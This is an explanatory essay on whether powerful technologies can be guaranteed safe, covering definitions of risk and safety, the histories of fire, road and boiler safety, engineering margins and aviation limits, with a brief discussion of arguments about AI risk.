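# Can powerful technologies be guaranteed safe? Absolute safety, acceptable risk and dual use

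## What do "safe", "risk" and "guarantee" mean?

Safety is protection from harm. People who ask whether a technology is safe usually expect a yes or a no, while engineers, courts and regulators tend to answer with a level of risk. Much of the argument about dangerous technologies starts from that mismatch. Suppose Anna and Ben share a metal electric kettle. Anna calls it safe because the live parts are insulated, the model passed its tests, and people boil water this way every day without coming to harm. Ben disagrees because a voltage surge could break through the insulation and put a lethal current on the handle. They agree on every fact about the kettle and disagree only about what "safe" means. Ben takes it to mean that the kettle cannot hurt anybody, while Anna takes it to mean that the kettle is very unlikely to.

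In *Safety Engineering*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls what Ben wants absolute safety, the certainty that no accident or other harm will happen. Anna's kettle has relative safety, meaning that harm is possible but unlikely. Hansson finds both concepts useful and says that confusing them causes many misunderstandings between experts and the public.

The absolute and relative senses of "safe" do not divide neatly between laypeople and experts. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) studied everyday English and found that speakers often use "safe" in comparative form, which makes little sense if safety is all or nothing, according to their abstract as reprinted on the food-safety site barfblog. Experts also disagree among themselves. In *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) put that question to 518 people, mainly in North America, about half of them safety professionals.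 The most common answer, preventing injuries and accidents, came from 24%. Another 12% answered with managing risk, and only 2% with the absence of harm. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

Much of the vocabulary for sorting out such disagreements comes from Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for committees that write product standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The mains current and boiling water in the kettle are both hazards, even when the kettle works perfectly. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. An electric shock can be severe enough to kill. Its probability depends on the chance that the insulation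 fails, somebody touches the kettle, and the current flows long enough to injure them before a circuit breaker cuts it off.

ISO/IEC leave open how to combine probability with severity. Professional risk analysts usually multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and add up the products. The sum, which statisticians call the expected value, is the risk. It forecasts the total harm well over many similar and independent cases, but it can mislead over a few. Suppose there are two medicines for a whole population. The first has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, the second has an even chance of killing 30, and otherwise neither kills anyone. Expected deaths are 10 for the first medicine and 15 for the second, so the first has the lower risk on this measure. Many sensible people would still choose the second because it can never kill more than 30.

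"Risk" also has looser uses. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) lists five common ones and illustrates them with smoking: lung cancer is a risk (an event), smoking is a risk (a cause), and the risk that smoking shortens a life may be as high as 50% (a probability). Using "hazard" for the cause and "risk" for probability combined with severity avoids most of the confusion.

Uncertainty, by contrast, means not knowing the probabilities, or not knowing all the possible outcomes. Hansson points out that probabilities are fully known almost only in textbook cases such as fair dice and coins. Elsewhere, people simplify an uncertain situation by treating the probabilities as known. If an engineer tells Ben that the insulation fails in one kettle per million, Ben still has to ask whether the engineer is right. Hansson argues that, for a non-expert, the possibility of expert error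 may be the largest part of the danger. The stakes also matter. Hansson imagines opening a revolver, checking it carefully and concluding that it is empty. If somebody then points it at Hansson's head and asks permission to pull the trigger, it is still reasonable to refuse, because a mistake would now do more harm even though the evidence is the same.

In *Risk and Safety*, Carl Mitcham draws on a 1991 book by the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette to say that formal risk assessments are usually wrong by a factor of 10,000 to 1,000,000, and that they mostly predict too few deaths. He is referring to extremely complex cases, which assessors take on because there are no good statistics for them. Errors that large would be hard to believe for road accidents, where good statistics exist.

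The residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has fitted the insulation and the electrician has installed the breaker. Ben could eliminate this risk by boiling water on a gas ring, but that would put an open flame in the kitchen. ISO/IEC warn committees about measures that reduce one risk but introduce another that is itself intolerable.

### Who judges that a risk is acceptable?

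Under the best-known modern definition of safety, whether the kettle is safe depends on somebody judging its residual risk to be small enough. William Lowrance wrote in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) that "a thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable". Under this definition, people measure how large a risk is and use their values to judge whether it is acceptable. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), the first edition of Guide 51, likewise treats evaluating risk as an empirical, scientific activity and judging safety as something that depends partly on the society doing the judging. Anna's kettle could therefore stop being safe without changing, if people came to expect more of kettles.

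Lowrance's definition works poorly when people don't know about a risk. Suppose a batch of kettles left the factory with hairline cracks in the insulation, and the buyers, unaware of the cracks, are content. By Lowrance's definition the kettles are safe until somebody finds the cracks. In 1983 Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed, as Mitcham recounts it, that the people who judge the risks must do so with adequate knowledge, just as consent must be informed as well as free. On the strictest reading, adequate knowledge is full knowledge, and the cracked kettles were never safe. That is surely the right verdict on the kettles, but nobody can be sure of knowing every risk, so on this reading nobody can be quite sure that anything is safe.

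In 1986 the political theorist Langdon Winner rejected defining safety as acceptable risk. In Winner's view, older safety campaigns had a clear aim, which was to eliminate particular workplace dangers and health hazards. Defining safety as acceptable risk replaces that aim with weighing and comparing, on which people seldom agree. Some practitioners also object. Fred Manuele and Bruce Main, in EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*, describe a conference audience that responded to the phrase by asking "Acceptable to whom?", and a class of safety specialists whom no instructor could persuade to give up zero risk as the goal. Winner's political complaint is serious, because a vague standard is easier to weaken than a ban. But it doesn't address the difficulty that many hazards, such as mains current, come with the thing people want.

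Lowrance's definition has a different problem when people accept a great deal of danger. Manuele and Main quote the racing driver Mario Andretti, who remembered years in which as many as six drivers died. Drivers, car owners, broadcasters and spectators knew this and carried on. They had judged the risk acceptable, but it would be odd to call the cars safe. A large enough gain can make a high risk worth taking without lowering it. "Safe" in its relative sense therefore seems to require that the risk be low as well as acceptable.

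### Absolute safety in the standards

Guide 51 has had three editions, and its wording on absolute safety has softened. The introduction to the 1990 edition says "There can be no absolute safety". ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999) repeats the sentence in clause 5.1 and concludes that a product, process or service can only be relatively safe. The clauses on safety and tolerable risk in the 2014 edition no longer contain the sentence. They state that all products and systems include hazards and therefore some residual risk, and they mention absolute safety only as an ideal to balance against what is achievable. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025, so it remains in force.

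The definition of safety has changed less. In 1999 it was "freedom from unacceptable risk", and since 2014 it has been freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms and say both depend on society's current values. They also want committees to use the word "safe" less, for example by replacing "safety helmet" with "protective helmet", because buyers may take "safety" as an assurance that no risk exists.

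The 2014 edition also contains a gloss on "safe" that is hard to reconcile with the definition. According to the gloss, people are mistaken to think that a safe thing protects them from all hazards, because it protects them only from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm. But a harm can be unlikely and still so severe that society will not tolerate the risk. A product with such a risk is unsafe by the definition but may be safe by the gloss. The word "recognized" is awkward too, since a danger that nobody had noticed would not count against a product.

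### Is safety more than low risk?

Unnoticed dangers like these are central to *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), by the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson. Besides absolute and relative safety, they distinguish objective from subjective safety. The kettle is subjectively safe for Anna if she believes it is safe. It is objectively safe if harm is impossible, or improbable, whatever anyone believes. The owners of the cracked kettles believed their kettles were safe when they were not, while a nervous owner of a sound kettle has a safe kettle but doesn't believe it.

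Their main thesis is that relative safety depends on how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and how far the knowledge behind those estimates may be faulty, which philosophers call epistemic uncertainty. The kettle can illustrate the third factor. A shopkeeper sells a new design and has heard that its chance of a dangerous fault is 1 in 10,000. The shop also sells an older design, which a laboratory has taken apart and tested, putting the chance at 1 in 5,000. If risk is only probability times severity, the new kettle carries half the risk of the old one. Many buyers would still choose the old one, and with reason, because the lower estimate rests on hearsay.

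Engineers behave in a similar way. They make structures stronger than the expected load requires, and they add further barriers even where the calculated chance of needing them is tiny. Hansson holds that many such measures guard against unknown sources of failure, and so against uncertainty more than risk. A plainer explanation is that engineers know they can make mistakes in calculation or construction, and that unlikely failures can still happen, so they take extra care when much is at stake. This explanation needs no new concept of safety. The two accounts overlap, since allowing for one's own mistakes is a way of allowing for uncertainty. They differ on whether a suitably corrected probability can account for all of that uncertainty.

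Making safety depend partly on knowledge has the odd result that the new kettle becomes safer when a laboratory test confirms the shopkeeper's figure, although nothing in the kettle has changed. Möller (2005) accepts something like this in *Analysing Safety*, arguing that every evaluation of risk is an estimate, so a strictly objective concept of safety is out of reach and the nearest substitute is an intersubjective one. Roughly, how safe a thing is depends on the best judgement that informed people can reach together, so neither Anna's confidence nor Ben's alarm settles the matter alone.

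The risk researcher Terje Aven replied that the problem is a narrow definition of risk. As Raheemy and colleagues summarise his argument, safety is the opposite of risk if risk includes consequences and uncertainties as well as probabilities. The Society for Risk Analysis also calls safety the antonym of risk in its 2018 glossary. On Aven's broad definition, the untested kettle may carry the higher risk, so the two camps can rank the kettles the same way. They disagree largely about whether to count uncertainty as part of risk or separately. Both accept that a low figure for probability times severity does not by itself make a thing safe, because the figure may rest on very little evidence.

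### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee combines a judgement of safety with a commitment, but the commitment varies. The guarantor may claim that a harm is impossible, claim that its probability is below some bound, or promise only to pay compensation if it happens. "We guarantee that this kettle is safe" could mean any of these, and it has no definite meaning until the maker specifies the harm, the use, the period and the assumptions.

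The promise to pay is the weakest as a statement about safety, because a manufacturer can make it about a dangerous kettle and might find it cheaper to compensate a few families than to improve the insulation. The promise must still specify whether it covers scalds as well as shocks, whether it applies to a kettle that someone has dropped in the sink, how many years it lasts, and who pays if the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

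A bound on probability needs to state the period it covers, because the same figure can describe very different risks. Suppose the chance of a fatal shock from a kettle is one in a million. If that is the chance each time the kettle boils, a household that boils it four times a day for ten years does so about 14,600 times, and the chance of at least one fatal shock is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^14,600, or about 1.4% (1 in 69). If it is the chance over the kettle's whole life, the household's risk is only one in a million. The first calculation assumes that every boiling carries the same chance, independently of the others, which would not be true if the cord deteriorated with age. How low the bound should be is a separate question, for regulators and courts.

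Safety can be absolute when it means protection from one named cause within stated limits. *Absolute Safety*, an article in In Compliance Magazine, concedes that nobody is safe from every possible cause, since even a man in a straitjacket in a padded cell could be hit by a meteor. But insulation rated at 3,000 volts will not break down while the voltage across it stays within that rating, provided that it was properly made and has not deteriorated. At 10,000 volts it will fail. A mathematical proof that a system is safe is conditional in the same way.

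Such a guarantee holds only while its conditions do, and these can lapse without anyone noticing. In Compliance Magazine recounts that when the Golden Gate Bridge turned 50, the authorities closed it to vehicles, let pedestrians on, and realised during the festivities that the crowd was a far greater load than any traffic. The bridge stood, but a guarantee that assumed ordinary traffic would not have covered the crowd.

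Anna and Ben could now agree that if their kettle has this insulation, no current will pass through the insulation to the handle in normal kitchen use during the kettle's stated life, as long as the insulation is sound and the voltage stays below 3,000 volts. This claim doesn't cover Ben's surge, so he can reasonably keep worrying about it. Their remaining dispute is about how often the voltage in that kitchen goes above 3,000 volts, and how well anyone knows this.

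## What do fire, the wheel and other old technologies show?

Nobody has made fire absolutely safe. It still kills several thousand people a year in the United States, but it seldom destroys whole city districts, as it regularly did until about a century ago. People often cite old technologies such as fire when arguing about new ones, so it matters how the danger fell and by how much.

### Fire

London burned in 1135, 1212 and 1666, and Boston in 1711, 1760, 1787 and 1872. Wooden buildings stood close together, and people used open flames in them for light, heat and cooking. In *No silver bullet* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, credits the decline of such fires to many measures working together and finds none that would have been enough alone.

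One way to make fire safer was to get rid of the flames. Before matches, lighting a fire was hard work, so people often left one burning unattended all night. Medieval towns ordered residents to cover their fires after a certain hour, and the word "curfew" comes from the French for "cover the fire". Electric light and heating eventually replaced most of these flames in the home.

At first, however, electricity made fires more likely. Sparks from shoddy fittings or wiring could set a house alight, and buyers could hardly tell good insulation from bad by looking. In the 1890s, fire insurers, who paid for the losses, set up Underwriters Laboratories. Its engineers tested products against written standards and let manufacturers label the ones that passed. According to Crawford, electrical goods have improved so much since then that arson now causes more fires than either electronics or appliances.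 Anna relies on this kind of testing when she trusts a kettle because the model passed.

Even with fewer flames, one overlooked candle could burn down a wooden city. Crawford considers removing the fuel far more robust. Daniel Defoe wrote that London's buildings before 1666 looked as if they had been formed "to make one general Bonfire". Builders later turned to brick, stone and concrete, and building codes set the thickness of walls and the tests that materials had to pass. By the early 1900s a fire in a rich city usually stayed within one building. Wildfires at the edges of wild land are still an exception, and they destroyed most of Paradise, California, in 2018 and much of Lahaina, Hawaii, in 2023.

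Alarms let people start fighting fires sooner. A fire with plenty of fuel grows exponentially. If it doubles in size every minute, a crew that arrives ten minutes later faces a fire about a thousand times as large. Watchmen once had to spot the smoke and then run, shout or ring a bell. The telegraph and the telephone carried the message faster, and smoke detectors meant that nobody had to be awake to notice the fire. In an automatic sprinkler, the fire's heat breaks a bulb or melts a link in the sprinkler head, which releases the water without anyone having to act.

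Fire brigades also became better at fighting fires. Two lines of people passing buckets could not throw much water, or throw it far. The hose, invented in the late 1600s, let firefighters get close and aim at the base of the fire. Steam pumps sent water to the upper floors, and hydrants supplied the pumps once cities had enlarged their water systems to meet the sudden demand. Volunteer crews were often rowdy, and at least one fought a rival crew at the scene of a fire. In the nineteenth century, cities replaced volunteers with trained professionals.

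The Iroquois Theatre in Chicago opened in November 1903, and its management advertised it as "absolutely fireproof". On 30 December a spark from a stage light set fire to a curtain during a crowded matinee. The flames spread through the painted canvas scenery, the safety curtain jammed, and people found exits locked, hidden behind drapes or fitted with latches they didn't know how to open. About 600 people died. The building was sound enough to reopen as a theatre the next year. "Fireproof" was roughly true of the walls, but the audience had taken it to mean that they would be safe. After this fire and the one at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York in 1911, safety codes began to cover exits, doors and furnishings as well as walls.

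The fire scientist Vyto Babrauskas (2020), in *Fire Safety*, fitted a curve to all the available American figures on fire deaths. Fire killed 9.13 people per 100,000 in 1913 and 1.04 a year from 2010 to 2018. At those rates, it killed roughly 8,900 people in 1913, when the country had about 97 million people, and about 3,400 in 2018, when the population was more than three times as large.

Babrauskas says that statistics alone cannot show which measures caused the improvement. His own list, based on professional experience, includes several that Crawford leaves out: central heating in place of unreliable kerosene heaters, better education, better medical care for burned people, and less smoking. Other changes made fires more dangerous. From about 1970, plastics, which burn faster and hold more fuel, became common in furniture, and builders adopted lighter construction that resists fire less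 well. The trade site TheBigRedGuide reports a finding by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) that people in a home where a fire is reported are now more likely to die than they used to be, because of flammable contents and open floor plans. The average person is still much less likely to die in a home fire than in the past.

The decline has also partly reversed. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Death and Injury Risk*, which uses a somewhat broader count, puts the rate at 14.8 deaths per million people in 2000, 10.5 in 2015 and 13.1 in 2023. For 2024, NFPA's *Fire Loss in the United States During 2024* (2026) reports 1.39 million fires and 3,920 deaths.

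### The wheel and the vehicles built on it

It makes little sense to ask how many people the wheel has killed, though people sometimes cite it alongside fire as an ancient invention that turned out well. A wheel lets a load roll instead of scraping along the ground, whether in a wheelbarrow or a lorry. The danger comes mostly from what people mount on the wheels and how fast they drive it. A vehicle's kinetic energy, which a collision has to absorb, grows with its mass and with the square of its speed. A 1,500 kg car at 100 km/h has 4,000 times the kinetic energy of a 150 kg handcart at a walking pace of 5 km/h. Five thousand years of experience with carts is therefore weak evidence about the safety of cars, although both depend on the wheel.

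Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The headline is misleading because the 21% is the fall in deaths per head of population since 2011. *WHO new data*, from the road safety charity iRAP, gives the same fall in the rate but reports that the number of deaths fell by only 9%. World population growth of roughly 15% over those years accounts for the difference. Over the same period, people added more than a billion motor vehicles to the roads.

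The American record is longer and shows a greater contrast. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, 4,200 people died in 1913 and 44,762 in 2023, more than ten times as many. Yet deaths per 10,000 vehicles fell 95%, from 33.38 to 1.57. Total deaths rose because the number of vehicles grew about 219-fold, from 1.3 million to 284.6 million, while the death rate fell only to about a twenty-first of what it had been.

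Deaths per mile driven show the same thing. In 1923, the first year with a mileage estimate, 18.65 people died for every 100 million miles driven. In 2023 the rate was 1.38. If Americans had driven the miles of 2023 at the 1923 rate, about 606,000 of them would have died that year. They would surely never have driven so much if driving had stayed that dangerous. Part of the explanation is that safer driving made more driving tolerable, and the extra driving offset much of the gain.

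A mile of driving in the United States has become far safer, but an average American is about three times as likely to die in a motor-vehicle crash now as in 1913, when few people had a car. The 4,200 deaths in 1913 work out at about 4.3 per 100,000 people, against 13.4 in 2023. The National Safety Council states that motor-vehicle safety has improved greatly "by all measures", but for deaths per person that depends on the starting year. They have fallen by 56% since their peak in 1937. The death rate per mile is more useful for deciding how to make a journey, and the rate per person for deciding whether to build a society around the car.

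Federal figures are more recent but leave out some deaths that the Council counts. Deaths per mile fell by 64% between 1975 and 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* that 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, the second-lowest rate for any half-year on record. However, the Council's figures show that deaths per mile rose by 15% from 2019 to 2023.

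As with fire, this took many measures. The Roots of Progress lists several, including seat belts, air bags, crumple zones, traffic lights, divided highways, driving licences and campaigns against drunk driving. Deaths remain, and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, says that all road deaths are preventable and none is acceptable. Sweden's official goal of no road deaths reflects a similar view.

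### Steam boilers

A long run of boiler accidents led to a design standard that engineers can state as a formula. A steam boiler is dangerous because water under pressure can be much hotter than 100°C without boiling. At ten times atmospheric pressure, it boils at about 180°C. If the shell tears, the pressure drops at once and about a seventh of the water flashes into steam. That steam takes up more than 200 times the space all the water had filled, and its expansion can throw the boiler through a roof.

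Engineers learned how to prevent boiler explosions one failure at a time. In 1803 a high-pressure boiler designed by the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick blew up at Greenwich and killed several men. Trevithick then added a lead plug that would melt and release the steam if the water ran low. Others kept building boilers by rule of thumb. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers going home from prison camps. Around 1900, hundreds of boilers still exploded each year in the United States. In 1905 an old boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through the building, which collapsed and burned, killing 58 people.

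In 1907, Massachusetts adopted legal rules for building boilers. Other states wrote different ones, so a boiler that was lawful in one state could be unlawful in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code in 1915 and has revised it ever since.

The central calculation estimates the pressure at which a boiler's cylindrical shell will split lengthwise. This bursting pressure is about S × t × E / R, where S is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate, and R is the radius. A shell with a radius of 30 inches, made of half-inch steel plate that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with a seam 80% as strong as the plate, should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch. The early code allowed a fifth of the bursting pressure, so the owner could run this boiler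 at no more than 147 pounds per square inch.

The factor of five allows for flaws in the steel, rust, careless riveting and whatever else the formula leaves out. It is the kind of margin against ignorance that Hansson describes, and it works only if someone also checks the boiler as it ages. Explosions became rare over the following decades even as working pressures rose, but they did not stop. In 2017 a corroded steam vessel at a box factory in St. Louis exploded and killed four people, three of them at a neighbouring business.

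### Four levels of safety

Boilers became safer partly through better steel and partly through inspectors and licensed operators. Crawford argues more generally that a technology's safety depends on the laws and customs around it as well as on how it is made. He sorts technologies into four levels by how much care they demand from the people who use them.

| Level | How safe it is | Who may usually use it | Example |
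|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can use it safely | Generally no one | The most dangerous pathogens |
| 2 | Safe only with great care | Trained professionals | Flying an airliner |
| 3 | Safe unless someone is reckless or malicious | Most people, perhaps with a licence | Driving a car |
| 4 | Nobody can do serious harm with it | Anyone | Ordinary items allowed on an aircraft |

The scale shows how two people can disagree about whether a technology is safe and both be right. One may call a level 2 technology safe because professionals know how to handle it, while the other calls it dangerous because a careless or hostile user could do great harm with it. Crawford sees the same confusion in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Those who expect AI to kill everyone however carefully people design it place it at level 1. Companies that keep control of their systems and sell access online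 treat it as level 2. If it belongs at level 3, the main worry is a terrorist or other malicious user.

Crawford calls the scale oversimplified, and level 4 is an example. Taken literally, it is close to absolute safety, and few useful things would qualify. Airlines let passengers carry laptops, whose batteries can catch fire, and a kettle of boiling water can scald a child badly. Crawford uses "safe" in the relative sense throughout, so level 4 must mean that serious harm is very unlikely, which makes the line between levels 3 and 4 a matter of judgement. The scale also combines accidents with deliberate misuse, although a technology that is almost free of accidents can still be very useful to a murderer, and the two risks may call for different precautions.

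### Should a new technology be treated like the old ones?

Many people conclude from this history that a new technology should be treated the way fire, cars and boilers were. They reason that no powerful technology was ever perfectly safe, but people used these anyway, improved them as they went, and were better off for it.

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) makes a related argument about AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic, and he traces the fear back to the Greek myth of Prometheus, whom the gods punished for bringing fire to humanity. Andreessen grants that fire can burn down cities, but he thinks the myth ignores a much larger benefit, since fire also kept people warm and safe and became a foundation of civilization. He accepts that many technologies have led to bad outcomes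 and that a panic can contain a legitimate concern. He uses the history to explain why so many people are afraid, and argues separately that AI will not decide to kill people because it is not alive and has no goals.

The general lesson that perfect safety is an unreasonable condition to set before using something differs from Andreessen's argument that people usually exaggerate the dangers of new things. The histories of fire and boilers support the first much better than the second, because the people who worried were right in both cases. Cities burned and boilers exploded, and the danger fell because people took it seriously enough to write codes and pay inspectors.

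Another objection to Andreessen's argument is that lists of technologies people once feared tend to contain those still in use, such as fire, printing, trains and computers. Suppose people invent twenty technologies, make twelve of them safe enough to keep, and give up the other eight because they do too much harm. A list drawn from everyday life will include only the twelve, all of which turned out well. If only two had survived, the list's success rate would still be 100%. Such a list therefore cannot be used to judge how likely the next technology is to turn out well. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs raises a similar question about the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics that Andreessen recommends. He asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where they appear in the archive.

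Hydrogen airships are one of the missing cases. Hydrogen lifts well but burns fiercely. The German airship *Graf Zeppelin* flew more than a million miles without killing a passenger, which must have looked like good evidence of safety. Then in 1937 the *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey, and 36 people died. Passenger service by hydrogen airship ended, partly because aeroplanes were improving. Anyone who had warned against carrying passengers in hydrogen airships was right, so airships don't appear on lists of foolish fears.

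A defender could answer that the airship strengthens the historical record, because people tried it, found it too dangerous and dropped it, after harm that was terrible for the victims but small for the world. On this view, history assures us only that societies fix or abandon dangerous technologies, not that new ones are safe. I think this is the best version of the argument, but it needs the harm to be visible and the technology to be easy to give up. Neither was true of leaded petrol. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Andreessen himself denies that AI could be given up. In the version of his essay published by a16z, his investment firm, he compares AI to air and says that stopping its spread would take a totalitarian world government. If he is right, people can still hope to fix AI, but they cannot count on being able to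 abandon it as they did the airship.

The essayist Scott Alexander objects to a cruder form of the argument, in which somebody recalls one false alarm, such as an old fear of coffee, and concludes that AI will be fine too. One false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, and people have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. The argument would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this or could. Even an example picked at random would be weak evidence, and one sought out to support a conclusion already reached provides almost none.

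Alexander admits that his own side argues in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander thought this was a good warning against being sure that superintelligent AI is impossible, until he noticed that it has the same form as the story about coffee. At most, either story can make someone who claims to be certain less sure.

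The histories of fire, cars and boilers are better evidence than a single anecdote because each covers a century or more and includes the failures. They support the claim that a risk can fall very far without reaching zero. Fire deaths per head fell by almost nine-tenths in the United States, and road deaths per mile by more than nine-tenths. People reduced these risks by learning from disasters. The Iroquois fire led to better exits, and the explosion in Brockton led to rules for boilers. Each failure destroyed only one theatre or one factory, so people could count the dead, find out what had gone wrong and change the next building or boiler. Crawford, who wants people to welcome every partial improvement in AI safety, concedes in The Roots of Progress that some disasters may be too catastrophic to learn from in this way. Failures that leave no second try could hardly appear in a record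 like this one, because nobody would be able to write it.

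## How do engineers and courts decide how much risk to accept?

People can usually reduce a risk a long way but seldom to zero, so somebody has to decide when to stop. The decision is hard because safety measures cost money, can make a thing less useful, and can move the danger somewhere else. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives examples. A new guard may slow a machine. An extractor that clears fumes out of a workshop may expose the public to them. A platform fixed to scaffolding protects passers-by from dropped tools, but the scaffolders risk a fall when they put it up.

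Each further reduction in risk also tends to cost more than the last. Suppose dust in a factory would kill 100 workers over the coming decades, and a £1 million filter catches 90% of the dust that reaches it. If deaths fall in proportion to the dust, the first filter saves 90 lives at about £11,000 each. A second filter behind it saves 9 lives at about £111,000 each, and a third saves 0.9 of a life on average, at about £1.1 million per life. Even a tenth filter would let some dust through. A new invention can make a large reduction cheap, but most safety work eventually follows this pattern.

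### Four strategies of safe design

Engineers can do a lot to reduce risk before anyone specifies an acceptable level. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes four strategies that they use in many fields.

Hansson recommends starting by removing the hazard. A builder can use fireproof materials instead of trying to keep flammable ones cool, and a chemical plant can run a reaction at low pressure instead of building a vessel to withstand high pressure. Once the hazard is gone, a stuck valve or a forgetful operator cannot release it. But some hazards are essential to what a product does, as boiling water is to a kettle, and a substitute can bring its own hazards, as Ben's gas ring would.

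A safety factor is a margin of extra strength, such as the boiler code's factor of five. On a bridge it covers imperfect theory and human error as well as heavy loads and weak materials. In principle, engineers could replace part of it with a calculated probability of collapse, but that probability depends on rare extremes, for which they have little data. Two statistical curves can fit the same tests of steel about equally well but give very different estimates of how often a very weak piece turns up. Each factor also covers only one kind of failure. A bridge much stronger than it needs to be to carry heavy lorries may still crack from metal fatigue, which needs its own factor.

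Hansson calls automatic shutdown "negative feedback". A safety valve lets steam out of a boiler when the pressure gets too high, and a dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep. These devices can fail, and they work best where stopping is safe, as with a train but not an aeroplane in flight.

The fourth strategy is to use several independent barriers. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, pack clay around them and bury everything deep in rock, so that the clay and rock still hold the waste if a canister leaks. If two barriers each fail in one emergency out of 1,000, independently of each other, both fail together in one out of a million. But if a fire disables both at once in one emergency out of 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often. People can also be tempted to leave out later barriers because they trust the earlier ones. The *Titanic*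 had sixteen watertight compartments, any four of which could supposedly flood without danger, but lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, and the money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks the ship should still have lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. This is sensible, but the same reasoning would support adding a second and third set of lifeboats, so it doesn't establish how much protection is enough.

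It helps to estimate roughly how likely the analysis is to be wrong. Suppose it predicts one sinking in a billion voyages, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysts missed something and the true rate is one in 1,000 voyages. The overall chance of sinking is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, so the cost per life saved falls from $1 billion to about $1 million. The first set of lifeboats now looks worth buying, but a second set, which would help only if the first failed, may not be. Hansson could fairly object that the 1 in 1,000 chance of error is also unknown.

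### Inferring the limit from what people do or say

The American engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial and error, so historical accident statistics should show what risks people accept. In his data, people seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater when the risks were voluntary, as in a dangerous sport, than when they were involuntary. They seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. The risk they accepted also seemed to grow with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk.

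Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his patterns. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, not 3. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, without any figure for its benefit. The other three points gave roughly a sixth power. The two new curves crossed, so voluntary and involuntary risks did not differ by a fixed factor of 1,000. Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen add that Starr had included proper caveats, which people who cited his results often left out.

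Even perfect data on the risks people live with wouldn't show that they find those risks acceptable, since they may not know about them or may have no alternative. In 1978, psychologists instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought that current risks were too high, which undercuts Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. But when they said what level would be acceptable, they allowed more risk where they saw more benefit, much as Starr had supposed. The sample was too small and narrow to represent the country.

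Baruch Fischhoff, one of those psychologists, later argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1994) that people choose between courses of action, each with its own risks and benefits, rather than accepting risks in isolation. A driver may take an extra risk to overtake a slow car, and the same driver may delay a trip home until well after the bars have closed to avoid drunk drivers. Neither choice shows how much risk the driver accepts in general. On this view, nobody can say how much risk is acceptable without knowing what the risk is for and what the alternatives are.

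### One in a billion

Aviation regulators started from the accident record and settled on a number. Under the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), airliner makers should show that any system failure that could destroy the aircraft has an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore set a limit of one per ten million hours for all such failures together. Adding up every possible catastrophic failure was impractical, so they assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 kinds and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours.

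The target for airliners of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each kind of failure separately. An airliner with 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure, each exactly at the limit, would suffer one every ten million flight hours on average. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at about one per ten million flight hours for a failure that could kill a few people and one per 100,000 for a failure that might cause lesser injuries.

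The FAA considers more than the calculated probability of a catastrophe. As a rule, no single failure may cause one, however improbable that failure is, and a low calculated probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The calculation also leaves out pilots' mistakes, because the FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate their probability. It is also unclear whether tests could ever confirm so small a figure.

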